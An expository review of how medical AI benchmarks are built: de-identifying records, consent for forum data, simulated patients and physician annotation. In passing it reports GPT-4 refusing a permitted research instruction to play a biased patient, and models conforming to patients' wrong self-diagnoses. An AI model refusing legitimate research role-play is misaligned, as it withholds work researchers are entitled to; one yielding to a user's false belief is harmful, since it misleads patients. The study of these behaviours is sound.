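If 10,000 dialogues each contain four patient identifiers, a system with 99% recall will miss 400 identifiers. At 96%, the recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Houston, it would miss 1,600. If the 400 misses fall at random, about 394 dialogues will contain at least one. In practice misses cluster, because a system that fails to recognise a hospital's abbreviation will usually miss it again in the next note.

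### Replacing, checking and restricting

The second step is to replace what the software has found. A placeholder such as "[NAME]" is simple, but it makes any real name the software missed stand out. TiDE therefore substitutes realistic names and dates, a method called hiding in plain sight. A reader who sees "Mrs Harlow" cannot tell whether the name is a substitute or a real one that the software missed. The substitutes have to be consistent, or a daughter mentioned twice in a conversation will seem to be two people.

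Next, reviewers read a sample of the dialogues. If they read 200 of the 10,000, they can expect to find about eight with a surviving identifier. They can fix those eight, but about 386 affected dialogues remain among the 9,800 that nobody has read. The sample is mainly useful for showing how much and what kinds of detail the filter misses, so that the team can improve the instructions and run the filter again.

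The last step is to control who sees the data. MIMIC, a large collection of de-identified American hospital records, is open only to researchers who complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. They promise PhysioNet, which distributes the data, not to try to identify anyone or share their access. They also agree to report any passage the filter missed that might identify a person.

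These restrictions make it harder to test commercial models, most of which run on their makers' servers. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including by sending it through an online interface. The guidance also forbids outside services to retain the data, and strongly recommends that researchers use models they run themselves.

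### What filtering costs

Many of the details that identify a patient also help to diagnose her.

| Original detail | After filtering | What the interviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 74 with a new headache | Age removed | A main reason to suspect giant cell arteritis |
| Headache since 14 February, sight went grey on 3 March | Year only | The order of events and the urgency |
| Fever and rash in August after a walking holiday | Date shifted to January | A clue to an infection from a tick bite |
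| Breathless man who spent thirty years in a shipyard | Occupation removed | Possible exposure to asbestos |

Careful methods avoid some of these losses. Moving all of one patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them, although it can still change the season. Safe Harbor permits keeping the age of 74, so a filter that deletes it removes more than the law requires. In the Houston test, one simple system that combined patterns with a general-purpose name detector treated drugs, diagnoses and parts of the body as identifiers and made 7,832 unnecessary removals.

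Filtering can also make a benchmark unfair, because the doctor who made the reference diagnosis had the full record. If filtering removes the shipyard from the breathless man's record, the scorer may mark a system wrong for missing an asbestos-related disease even though it asked about his work.

*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) compares three kinds of replacement: placeholders, broad categories such as age bands, and random values of the same type. Language models acting as attackers recovered nothing from placeholders or categories, but the random values had a leakage rate of about 5%. On questions that asked for exact values, the scores were 0 for placeholders, 3.3% for categories and 7.5% for random values. This measure makes random values look better than they are, because it rewards a false age that happens to be near the true one and can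 mark a correct age band as wrong. In a diagnostic case, an age band is much safer than a false age. Changing the headache patient's age from 74 to 34 would nearly rule out the correct diagnosis.

### Cases without a real patient, or one step away

Builders can avoid most of this by inventing their cases, as the clinicians who wrote KlinikeBench did, though invented patients may be less realistic and a clinician may still borrow details from someone she has treated. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 3,600 sets of patient narratives from lists of symptoms. None of the narratives describes a real patient. Each set presents the same symptoms in three versions, from a plain statement to a rambling account.

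Role-played consultations are another option. Mama and colleagues describe a collection in which medical professionals played both doctor and patient. The transcripts average about 95 turns and include 167 respiratory cases. They contain the hesitations and misunderstandings of real speech without any real patient's medical history. Like interviews with patient actors, role-played consultations are expensive, and a doctor who plays a patient may describe symptoms more clearly than most patients would.

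A third approach has a language model turn de-identified hospital records into conversations. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) did this for 100 MIMIC patients. For each hospital stay, the model received the discharge notes, radiology reports, diagnoses and other events, then wrote a conversation between doctor and patient. Each patient's conversations, joined in order, average 1,670 turns over about 30 stays. The systems being tested read these conversations and answer short questions about them, so the benchmark measures how well they use a long patient history but doesn't test whether they can take one. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88.4% of the answerable questions about a single stay, but only 39.9% of those that combined information from several stays.

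Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) made the 385 dialogues in *ClinTraceBench* in a similar way, but used only MIMIC's structured fields, such as dates, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and drugs. They left out the free-text notes, where a doctor might mention a patient's job or family. Four models that read the full dialogues answered 63% to 71% of the questions correctly.

The two teams disagree about what they may redistribute. *MedLoCoMo*'s conversations, summaries and questions are free to download. According to its ethics statement, they are synthetic and the release contains no raw MIMIC tables or notes, but users should still treat them as sensitive medical data. Wang, Zhao and Zhao hold that MIMIC's restrictions also apply to their dialogues. They published the questions, answers and model predictions, but anyone who wants the dialogues must obtain access to MIMIC and regenerate them.

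PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) supports the stricter view. It asks researchers to treat any derived dataset as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. Taken literally, this would also cover the ClinTraceBench questions and answers, which include laboratory values from the records. The appendix of *MedLoCoMo* lists a "formed packet" for each stay among the released files, and its main text says these packets contain the discharge notes. If the released packets do contain the notes, they conflict with the paper's ethics statement.

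The language model invents what the patient says, but the sequence of stays, diagnoses and procedures comes from one real patient. *MedLoCoMo* favours patients with many admissions, and the longer such a sequence is, the fewer people share it. To identify the patient, an attacker would still need another source that recorded the same sequence, such as an insurer's files, so the risk is much lower than with a leaked name.

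### Forum posts and consent

Public forums provide patients' own words, which none of these methods can. The threads in ThReadMed-QA come from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. Munnangi and Savage started with about 1.8 million posts from 2015 to mid-2023. They kept threads in which the original poster asked at least two follow-up questions and a verified medical professional answered every one. They removed web addresses and dropped any conversation whose author had deleted the account or the post partway through. They do not report asking for consent, getting an ethics review or removing identifying details, and they have released the dataset publicly.

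HIPAA gives these posters little protection because it covers healthcare organisations and their contractors, not people who describe their own illness on a website. A person who asks strangers about a rash has not obviously agreed to appear in a permanent test set, though defenders of such datasets usually argue that the posts were already public and most posters use pseudonyms. Posters can later delete a post from Reddit, but not from copies that researchers have already downloaded.

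Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could tell that two accounts belonged to the same person, in some cases by splitting one user's Reddit history into two profiles. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. Those profiles contained more text than a single medical thread, but searching for a distinctive sentence from a thread can reveal the account that posted it and the person's other posts. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) warns that models may also infer sensitive facts that a text never states.

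Researchers could paraphrase the posts so that a search engine wouldn't find the originals, but that would discard the authentic wording that made the posts valuable. Restricting access, as PhysioNet does, would preserve the wording and at least require users to promise not to identify anyone, though it would not solve the problem of consent.

### Privacy against usefulness

The same conflict appears when a model answers a question with access to a patient's history. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) study what they call contextual leakage, in which an answer reveals a combination of facts that could identify the patient even without a name.

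The benchmark is based on summaries of published case reports. A language model inserted invented sensitive facts into the summaries, concerning stigmatised behaviour, mental health, social circumstances, or status that might identify someone. A second model wrote a clinical question that those facts would help to answer, and a third wrote a reference answer meant to be useful without revealing them. Two further models checked the results, and clinical experts reviewed a fifth of them. The benchmark has 2,938 items, of which 738 form the test set.

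An LLM judge scores each answer's usefulness from 0 to 5 against the reference answer. A smaller language model then checks the answer for each inserted fact. An answer counts as leaking if it reveals at least one of these facts.

| Model | Protection | Usefulness | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | None | 4.89 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | Privacy instruction | 4.88 | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 4.71 | 89.0% |
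| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Privacy instruction | 4.60 | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 | None | 4.54 | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 | Privacy instruction | 4.48 | 85.6% |
| Med42-v2-8B, a medical model | None | 3.87 | 85.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Further training | 4.25 | 50.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Random changes to word choice | 3.03 | 31.3% |

Telling models to protect privacy reduced leakage in some of them but had no effect on Qwen 3.6. The instruction worked best on identifying status, where Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed 36.1% of the facts without it and 6.2% with it. For mental health, the rate fell only from 88.3% to 61.1%. Random changes to word choice reduced leakage most, but they also damaged the medical content. Further training on the benchmark's own examples reduced leakage and made the answers more useful, though part of the gain in usefulness may come from learning the style of the reference answers.

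When Guan and colleagues limited GPT-5-nano to 100 words, leakage fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell only from 4.88 to 4.53. Much of the leaked information had apparently added little to the advice.

The leakage figures are better for comparing protections on one model than for ranking models. In a sample of 50 cases per model, the automatic judge found leaks in 80% of Qwen 3.6's answers and 28% of GPT-5-nano's. Human reviewers found leaks in 41% of each model's answers. The judge missed leaks in GPT-5-nano's long answers and overcounted them in Qwen's.

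The benchmark also counts facts as leaks regardless of who receives the answer. In one of its examples, the model tells a patient that living in a car without a refrigerator will make it hard to store injections. The preferred answer recommends "proper medication storage", which is more discreet but does not help someone who has nowhere to keep the drug cold. Guan and colleagues themselves cite the theory of contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is appropriate if it suits the setting and the recipient. By that standard, the first answer is good care when only the patient reads it but breaches privacy if it ends up in a public dataset.

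## Simulating the patient

A simulated patient has to stick to the case record while talking like someone who does not know what is wrong with her. Developers usually give both tasks to one language model. The model's instructions, and any checks on its replies, largely determine how hard it is for an interviewer to get the facts.

### What happens in one turn

The model that plays the patient receives a persona, a set of disclosure rules and the case record without the diagnosis. The rules cover what the patient says first, what she reveals only when asked, and how she answers questions that go beyond the record. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners. On average, its patients have 4.9 symptoms but mention only 2.2 of them in the opening complaint.

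Suppose an interviewer asks the headache patient whether she has any trouble eating. The software sends the model this question along with the record, the persona, the rules and the conversation so far. Because the question concerns eating, the rules allow the model to use the entry about her jaw. Her persona is someone who answers briefly and blames her age, so she might reply that her jaw gets tired when she chews, but that this is what happens at 74. She doesn't mention her scalp or eyesight because nobody has asked about them.

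The simulated patient may be asked about something her record doesn't mention, such as whether she has been abroad. Developers disagree about how she should respond. The MedRoundsQA patient says she doesn't know, while the ClinDEF patient improvises an answer. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem for examinations and tests by taking those results directly from the record instead of from the patient. If the record has no result, the system is told only that it is unavailable.

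Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, made these steps traceable. They tested a chatbot that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. Every fact in their patient records has a number. For each question, the model playing the patient lists the numbers of the relevant facts, rewords each fact to suit the persona, and then composes the reply. Fact 3.2, "Individual Psychotherapy", might become "talked to someone". The software removes the numbers before sending the reply to the chatbot, but the researchers keep them so they can trace each phrase to its source.

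Simulated patients also need some form of memory in long interviews, or they may contradict themselves. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, gave each model the ten most recent messages and a summary of what the patient had and had not yet disclosed. They updated the summary every four questions.

Withholding the diagnosis stops the simulated patient from naming it, but a capable model can often infer it from the symptoms. A model that infers giant cell arteritis from the headache patient's record could add typical symptoms, such as fever or weight loss, that the record does not contain.

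### How a simulated patient can spoil the headache case

| Fault | What the headache patient might say | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a symptom | Her neck is stiff and light hurts her eyes | The interviewer has good reason to pursue meningitis |
| Denying a recorded symptom | Eating gives her no trouble at all | A good question rules out the right diagnosis |
| Revealing everything at once | Her head hurts, her jaw aches when she eats and her sight went grey twice | The interviewer no longer has to ask |
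| Using a doctor's vocabulary | She has jaw claudication and transient visual loss | She has already interpreted the symptoms |
| Cooperating too readily | Asked if there is anything else, she lists her scalp, jaw and eyes | One vague question does the work of three good ones |

The first two faults can make a competent interviewer fail, while the others can let a poor one pass. The others are also harder to spot, because everything the patient says matches her record.

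### Free replies and prepared ones

In most benchmarks, the model playing the patient writes each reply from scratch. This lets it answer any question and take on any persona, but it could invent something in any reply.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write the patient's lines and another to choose among them. Before any interview, UserLM-8B, a model trained on what people type to chatbots, writes several possible utterances for each feature in a patient's record. During the interview, the second model only picks the utterance that fits the question. In the headache case, UserLM-8B might write half a dozen ways of saying that the patient's jaw aches when she chews, and the second model would pick one when the interviewer asked about eating.

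Reviewers can read the whole pool in advance, which is impossible when replies are generated during the conversation. Chouayfati and colleagues also argue that the design reduces invented symptoms and makes the patient's replies reproducible. However, the second model can still choose the wrong line. It might offer the line about her jaw when the interviewer asked about her appetite, or fail to choose that line when asked "does it hurt to talk for long?" A prepared line also can't refer to anything the interviewer has just said, so the patient may sound as if she is not listening.

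Chouayfati and colleagues use giant cell arteritis as an example. One interviewer asks about its typical symptoms, and another asks only about stress, screens and migraine. Both draw on the same pool, so the difference in what they learn comes from their questions.

A third design keeps free replies but checks each one before the interviewer sees it. In *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the reply and another splits it into separate medical claims. For each claim, the software retrieves the five closest entries from an index of medical terms in which the patient's symptoms and medicines are marked. The second model judges whether the record supports the claim. If a patient has chest pain and no diabetes, "my chest feels heavy" passes and "I take my diabetes pill" fails. After a failure, the first model receives an explanation of the error and tries again,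 up to twice.

The checker also examines denials. A patient may deny a recorded symptom only if her persona gives her a reason to, such as poor memory or shame. In one set of test conversations, no flagged claim reached the interviewer. This shows that the blocking works, but an invention the checker missed would still get through. When Mansouri and colleagues raised two communication problems from absent to severe, the share of facts that stayed true to the record fell from 99.6% to 93.3%.

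### Do the replies match the record?

The most detailed check of this kind comes from the antidepressant study. Shawon and colleagues built 60 patient records from the statistics of a large American health database and combined them with different personas to produce 500 conversations. The simulated patients expressed 8,210 medical facts, and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rated 96.6% of them accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported by the record. That is about 16 facts per conversation, with slightly more than one inaccurate or unsupported fact for every two conversations.

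To test the judge, a registered nurse and a psychology graduate labelled 1,786 facts from 100 of the conversations. They found 109 unsupported statements, while the judge found 76, so the true rate of invention is probably higher than 2.3%. Most of the inventions were small, such as a painkiller, a vitamin, a headache or neck pain. In the headache case, though, invented neck pain could mislead an interviewer.

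The researchers had also planted 292 errors by swapping facts for similar ones, for example "hypertension" for "prehypertension". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.73 overall but only 0.30 on the planted errors. Part of the drop is an artefact, since kappa tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same label. The other agreement figures imply that an annotator accepted about a fifth of the planted errors as accurate. Subtle distortions are therefore probably somewhat more common than the judge's figure of 1.1%, but they still seem to be rare.

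The persona strongly affected how often simulated patients gave unsupported facts. Among patients with the same level of health literacy, 0.4% of the facts from cooperative patients were unsupported, compared with 0.7% from hostile patients and 10.0% from distracted ones. A model playing a distracted patient has to ramble, and it seems to make up medical details as it does so.

This check covers only how the patient worded the facts the model had selected. If she answers a question about her sleep with a true statement about her tablets, it still counts as accurate. Reading whole conversations can catch such mistakes. For GPAgentBench-2K, Chen and colleagues had two senior physicians read a random sample of complete interviews and judge factual consistency, clinical realism and adherence to the persona. The personas combine six temperaments, three levels of language, two of recall and three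 of confusion, giving 108 possible patients for each record. Chen and colleagues report high performance on all three criteria and strong agreement between the physicians.

### Do they sound like patients?

A simulated patient can give accurate answers and still not sound like a real patient. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic in which one model plays the patient, a second reports examination and test results, and a third compares the final diagnosis with the reference diagnosis. Three clinicians rated 20 of its conversations and gave the patients 6.7 out of 10 for realism. They complained that the patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's question back. All three raters were co-authors of the study, so the score is more likely to be too high than too low.

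Comparisons with human actors support the complaints. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues took 21 transcripts of interviews with patient actors about respiratory problems, containing 1,095 exchanges. They put the clinicians' original questions to ten language models, each playing the same patient from a structured profile. This let them compare each model's reply with the actor's reply to the same question.

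The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o, with 11.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 13.2, came close. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 words, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 38.9, and Mixtral, an older open model, averaged 89.7. Longer replies give a patient more room to reveal facts that nobody asked for.

All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the actors and fewer interjections, such as "um" and "well". Their replies also stayed closer to the question. On a measure of similarity in meaning between question and reply, the actors scored 0.60 and the models between 0.67 and 0.73. The models drifted less than people do, and less often answered half the question or returned to something they had said earlier. No model was the most human-like on every measure, but Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues judged Gemini 2.5 Flash the most consistent.

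Patient actors are also imitating patients, and they usually know what the exercise is meant to test. A model that behaved exactly like them would meet the standard that medical schools use, but it might still behave differently from a frightened person at home.

### The clinicians who preferred the virtual patients

One result from Fang and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They asked 30 clinicians to rate 50 conversations from 1 (completely unrealistic) to 5 (indistinguishable from real patients), without telling them where each one came from. In 35 of the conversations, a clinician talked to a virtual patient from KlinikeBench. The other 15 came from the MTS-Dialog collection.

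| Quality rated | KlinikeBench patients | MTS-Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disclosure of the history | 3.69 | 3.43 |
| Appropriate emotion | 3.50 | 3.31 |
| Human-likeness | 3.76 | 3.45 |

Asma Ben Abacha and colleagues, who published MTS-Dialog in 2023, started with written clinical notes, and annotators with medical training wrote a conversation to fit each one. Because the conversations are not recordings, the clinicians' judgments do not show that the software seemed more human than real people. Fang and colleagues describe the MTS-Dialog conversations in one place as real conversations between patients and clinicians, but elsewhere they correctly call them "realistic" and say that they derive from patient records.

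The clinicians therefore preferred one kind of invented dialogue to another. A writer who has to fit a note's contents into a short conversation may well make the patient give facts quickly and in tidy order, which would lower the scores for disclosure and human-likeness. The comparison also includes only 15 MTS-Dialog conversations. Thirty people rated each one, so each conversation's average is fairly precise, but a few stilted examples could still account for a gap of 0.3 points.

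The ratings provide some evidence that clinicians find KlinikeBench's simulated patients acceptable to talk to. Between 53% and 65% of the scores were 4 or 5, depending on the quality rated. To learn whether the simulated patients resemble real ones, the researchers would have to mix the simulated conversations with transcripts of real consultations, which privacy rules make hard to obtain.

### Vague patients

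Real patients forget dates, misname their medicines and wander off the subject. Mansouri and colleagues sorted such problems into six kinds: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance caused by stigma or culture, and fixed beliefs picked up online. Each has five levels of severity. In the main experiment, seven open-weight models interviewed simulated patients drawn from a set of 300 cases. Every patient had two of the six problems, at mild to fairly severe levels.

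Diagnostic accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than with ideal patients, and conversations were 34% to 55% longer. A single problem lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. The smallest models lost about 1.4 times as much accuracy as the largest. A physician and a nurse rated the conversations highly for truth and realism, but their ratings don't show how common such patients are. The size of the drop depends on how severe the researchers made the problems, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose in a clinic.

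Some of the drop may also be unavoidable. If the headache patient has forgotten that her sight went grey, no question will make her remember, and even an excellent doctor would miss that clue. A fair test would need to measure how well skilled clinicians do with the same vague patients.

In the antidepressant study, the errors arose partly when the chatbot converted what patients said into standard medical terms, which it has to do before it can recommend a drug. It picked the right term for 81.9% of the facts when patients spoke precisely, 69.6% when they used plain language and 47.6% when they had limited health literacy. Its recommendations became less accurate too. A patient in the last group might mention "my morning pill" for her nerves, which isn't enough to identify the drug as fluoxetine, so a good interviewer would ask to see the packet. MedRoundsQA, whose personas also vary in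 education and language, allows a similar comparison for diagnosis.

### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) studies simulated patients who arrive with a wrong diagnosis of their own. For each of 1,273 exam questions, a model chose the most tempting wrong answer, and the simulated patient argued for it through three rounds of conversation. The patient still mentioned the facts that contradicted it but played them down.

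| System under test | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

The patient describes her history, symptoms and test results in her first message, so this experiment tests whether a system yields to pressure but barely tests how well it asks questions. With a neutral patient, accuracy stayed within six points of the score on the plain exam questions. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones resisted pressure better, so current models may lose less accuracy.

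Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as a sign that the models conformed. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of conformity than this match. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match her belief a third of the time, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's belief.

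Instructions that warned the models about bias did not reliably help. Most of the systems recovered 10 to 39 points when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues attribute this gain to separating talking from reasoning, but o1-mini may simply have been better at diagnosis than most of the models it replaced.

Schmidgall and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they gave AgentClinic's patients cognitive biases, including a tendency to self-diagnose. GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor fell only from 52% to 48%, possibly because the model playing the patient acted the biases poorly. In a test of gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 conversations. Developers train these models to be helpful and inoffensive, which makes it hard for them to play a prejudiced or obstructive patient.

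### Patients who hold something back

The headache patient might not mention her eyesight because she is afraid of losing her driving licence. She might lie if asked directly, and tell the truth only to someone who had first put her at ease. *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 cases built around such concerns, including fears, misconceptions and worries about cost. The cases come from the same Reddit forum as ThReadMed-QA.

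In most simulators, the model playing the patient decides for itself when to open up. Han and colleagues use a formula. After each message from the interviewer, a model scores it on ten features, such as emotional responsiveness and whether it gives the patient room to speak. From these scores and the overlap between the message and the hidden concern, the software computes a probability $p_t$ that the message would draw the concern out. It then updates a running total:

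$$E_{t+1} = \alpha E_t + (1 - \alpha)\,p_t$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how much earlier messages count. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and three good messages each score 0.8, the total rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. The patient reveals her concern when the total passes a high threshold or stays above a lower one for several turns, so one well-phrased question may not be enough. The software also blocks progress on a turn in which the interviewer just runs through the benchmark's categories, for instance by asking whether she has any financial concerns.

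The study compared five models with 159 clinicians recruited online, most of them early in their careers. In conversations of about eight turns, the clinicians drew out 55.8% of the hidden concerns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew out 52.2%, and GPT-5.2 only 24.7%. The clinicians also did best at the next task, addressing a patient's main concern so that she would accept the recommended plan.

Results from longer conversations cast some doubt on the formula. With up to 20 turns, two small models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, drew out more than 93% of the concerns, while GPT-5.2 stayed at about 25%. Yet when Qwen had to list what it had learned, it correctly identified only 6% of them. Either it missed what the patient told it, or the software counted concerns as revealed when the patient had said little about them. GPT-5.2, by contrast, correctly listed 41% of the concerns in the eight-turn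 test, many more than it had drawn out, so it must have inferred some from the patient's notes or from hints. Han and colleagues track such cases separately, because correctly guessing a patient's concern is not the same as hearing it from her.

### Changing the model that plays the patient

If scores depend heavily on which model plays the patient, a ranking of doctor models partly reflects how well each one works with a particular simulator. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 as the doctor correctly diagnosed 52% of cases when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. With 215 cases, each figure has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 as the patient tended to echo the question, while GPT-4 more often added a new detail. The higher score with GPT-4 does not show that it simulates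 patients more realistically, because a simulator that volunteers too much information would also raise scores.

Fang and colleagues ran a larger test, in which eight systems interviewed the patients in 50 KlinikeBench cases, first with the usual patient model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then with each of ten others. A system passed a case only if it made the right diagnosis, raised every must-ask topic and took every required action. A separate experiment on conversation length used GPT-5.4-mini on the same 50 cases, and comparing the two runs gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance.

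| System under test | Usual patient | Usual patient, separate run | Range with ten other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 28% | 26–34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 34% | 28–38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20% | 22% | 24–36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 20% | 6–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 20% | 14–24% |

The usual patient, GPT-5.4-mini, may be the most difficult, but some of the difference could be variation between runs. The average pass rate across all eight systems was 19% with GPT-5.4-mini and between 23% and 26% with each of the other patients. However, Claude Opus 5 gained 10 points and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 12 in the separate run, which also used GPT-5.4-mini. With 50 cases, each case is worth two points, and a system that asks one question fewer can fail a case it passed before. The clearest sign of a real effect is that Grok 4.7 did better with all ten other patients than in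 either run with GPT-5.4-mini.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is broadly stable, but it is much more stable at the bottom than at the top. Claude Sonnet 5 and two Gemini models took the bottom three places with all ten substitute patients, although one of them once tied with another model for third-last place. GPT-6 Astra came first with the usual patient but tied for first only once with the substitutes, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each led or tied for the lead at least twice.

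Schmidgall and colleagues suspected that a model has an advantage when it interviews a copy of itself, because models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. The KlinikeBench scores show no such advantage. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 10% of cases when it also played the patient, its second-lowest result, and GPT-6 Astra passed 28%, slightly below its usual level. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing every system against a panel of different patient models. The KlinikeBench results suggest that each pairing should also be repeated several times, because one run on 50 cases can't separate systems only a few points apart.

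## Expert annotation and disagreement between doctors

A benchmark depends on doctors' judgment at several points. Doctors correct case records, as the residents did for MedRoundsQA, and rate how realistic simulated patients sound, as they did for KlinikeBench. They also write the criteria for a good answer and decide whether each answer meets them. Qualified doctors often label the same answer differently, and how a benchmark handles these disagreements affects what its scores mean.

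### Organising the work

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its annotation process in unusual detail. Working in three groups, 141 physicians built the benchmark, which has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. The largest group, 100 hospital doctors, wrote about 1,800 of the cases after training and a pilot round. Colleagues from the same specialty reviewed their cases, and 19 senior doctors inspected between 10% and 30% of each doctor's work, depending on its quality. The team dropped any case that still had problems after three rounds of revision. Writing a case took 8 to 16 hours, and checking it took another 2 to 4.

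Practice items with known answers are useful because annotators can misunderstand a task without anyone noticing. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset in which 123 people, not chosen for medical expertise, judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Some of them marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. A few practice items could have exposed this misunderstanding before the labelling began.

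Annotators also need to label each item independently, because a colleague's label can sway them just as the reference diagnosis can sway someone reviewing a case. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* shows how large this effect can be. For this 2026 benchmark, physicians tagged whether each choice in a clinical case promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral, and two physicians had to approve each case. Eight physicians who had helped to build or approve the benchmark then tagged all 50 cases again without seeing the approved tags or each other's. On average, two physicians gave the same tag only 59% of the time, and their tags matched the approved ones 70% of the time.

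Blinding means hiding information that could sway an annotator, such as which model wrote an answer. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, hid the models' names and the automatic graders' verdicts. Two independent clinicians judged whether each of 50 replies responded appropriately to a question with information missing. One accepted 52% of the replies and the other accepted 70%, and they agreed on 74% of them. Afrasyab, a physician, also labelled the replies and agreed with the stricter clinician on 94%. If Afrasyab and that clinician had been the only raters, the question would have seemed easy to judge.

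Agreement also depends on what the annotators are judging. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) measured how consistently annotators ranked consultations, using a statistic that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The values ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 on criteria written for each case, such as whether the system took a full history or noticed danger signs. Agreement was poor on some general qualities, such as whether the system explained things clearly.

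A protocol also needs a rule for settling disagreements. A third doctor can decide, the annotators can discuss the item, or the team can drop it, as Mohamed and colleagues did when two doctors disagreed about a question. Dropping disputed items raises the reported agreement but leaves only cases that doctors find easy to agree on. Whatever the rule, the team should publish the original labels, which Doctorina MedBench did not keep.

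### HealthBench

The largest well-documented project of this kind is HealthBench, the next-reply test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks*, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. Language models generated most of the conversations, and the developers filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency before the physicians started writing.

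The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The score divides the points a reply earns by the most it could have earned:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

Final scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the criteria for a conversation about a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the user in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. A reply that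 mentions fluids but neither a dose nor emergency help therefore gets −3 out of 25. Telling the user at the start to call for help is worth 20 points more than never mentioning it, compared with 15 points for the two treatment criteria together.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of these criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation. The other 15% came from a shared set of 34, which HealthBench calls consensus criteria. The consensus criteria cover important behaviour, such as referring emergencies, and several physicians validated each one. Of all the criteria used, 30% described content to avoid.

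To check the grading, 186 of the physicians judged whether replies met these 34 criteria. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. GPT-4.1, which normally does the grading, agreed with the physicians about as often as the physicians agreed with each other. This check provides no agreement figures for the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of the rubric.

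### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI followed this in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. Its 525 tasks come from real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 190 physicians from more than 50 countries contributed, and that the tasks cover advice on patient care, writing documents and finding evidence. As before, the model writes only the next reply. A newer model, GPT-5.4, grades it. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the score is adjusted for length, since longer replies can do better in automatic grading.

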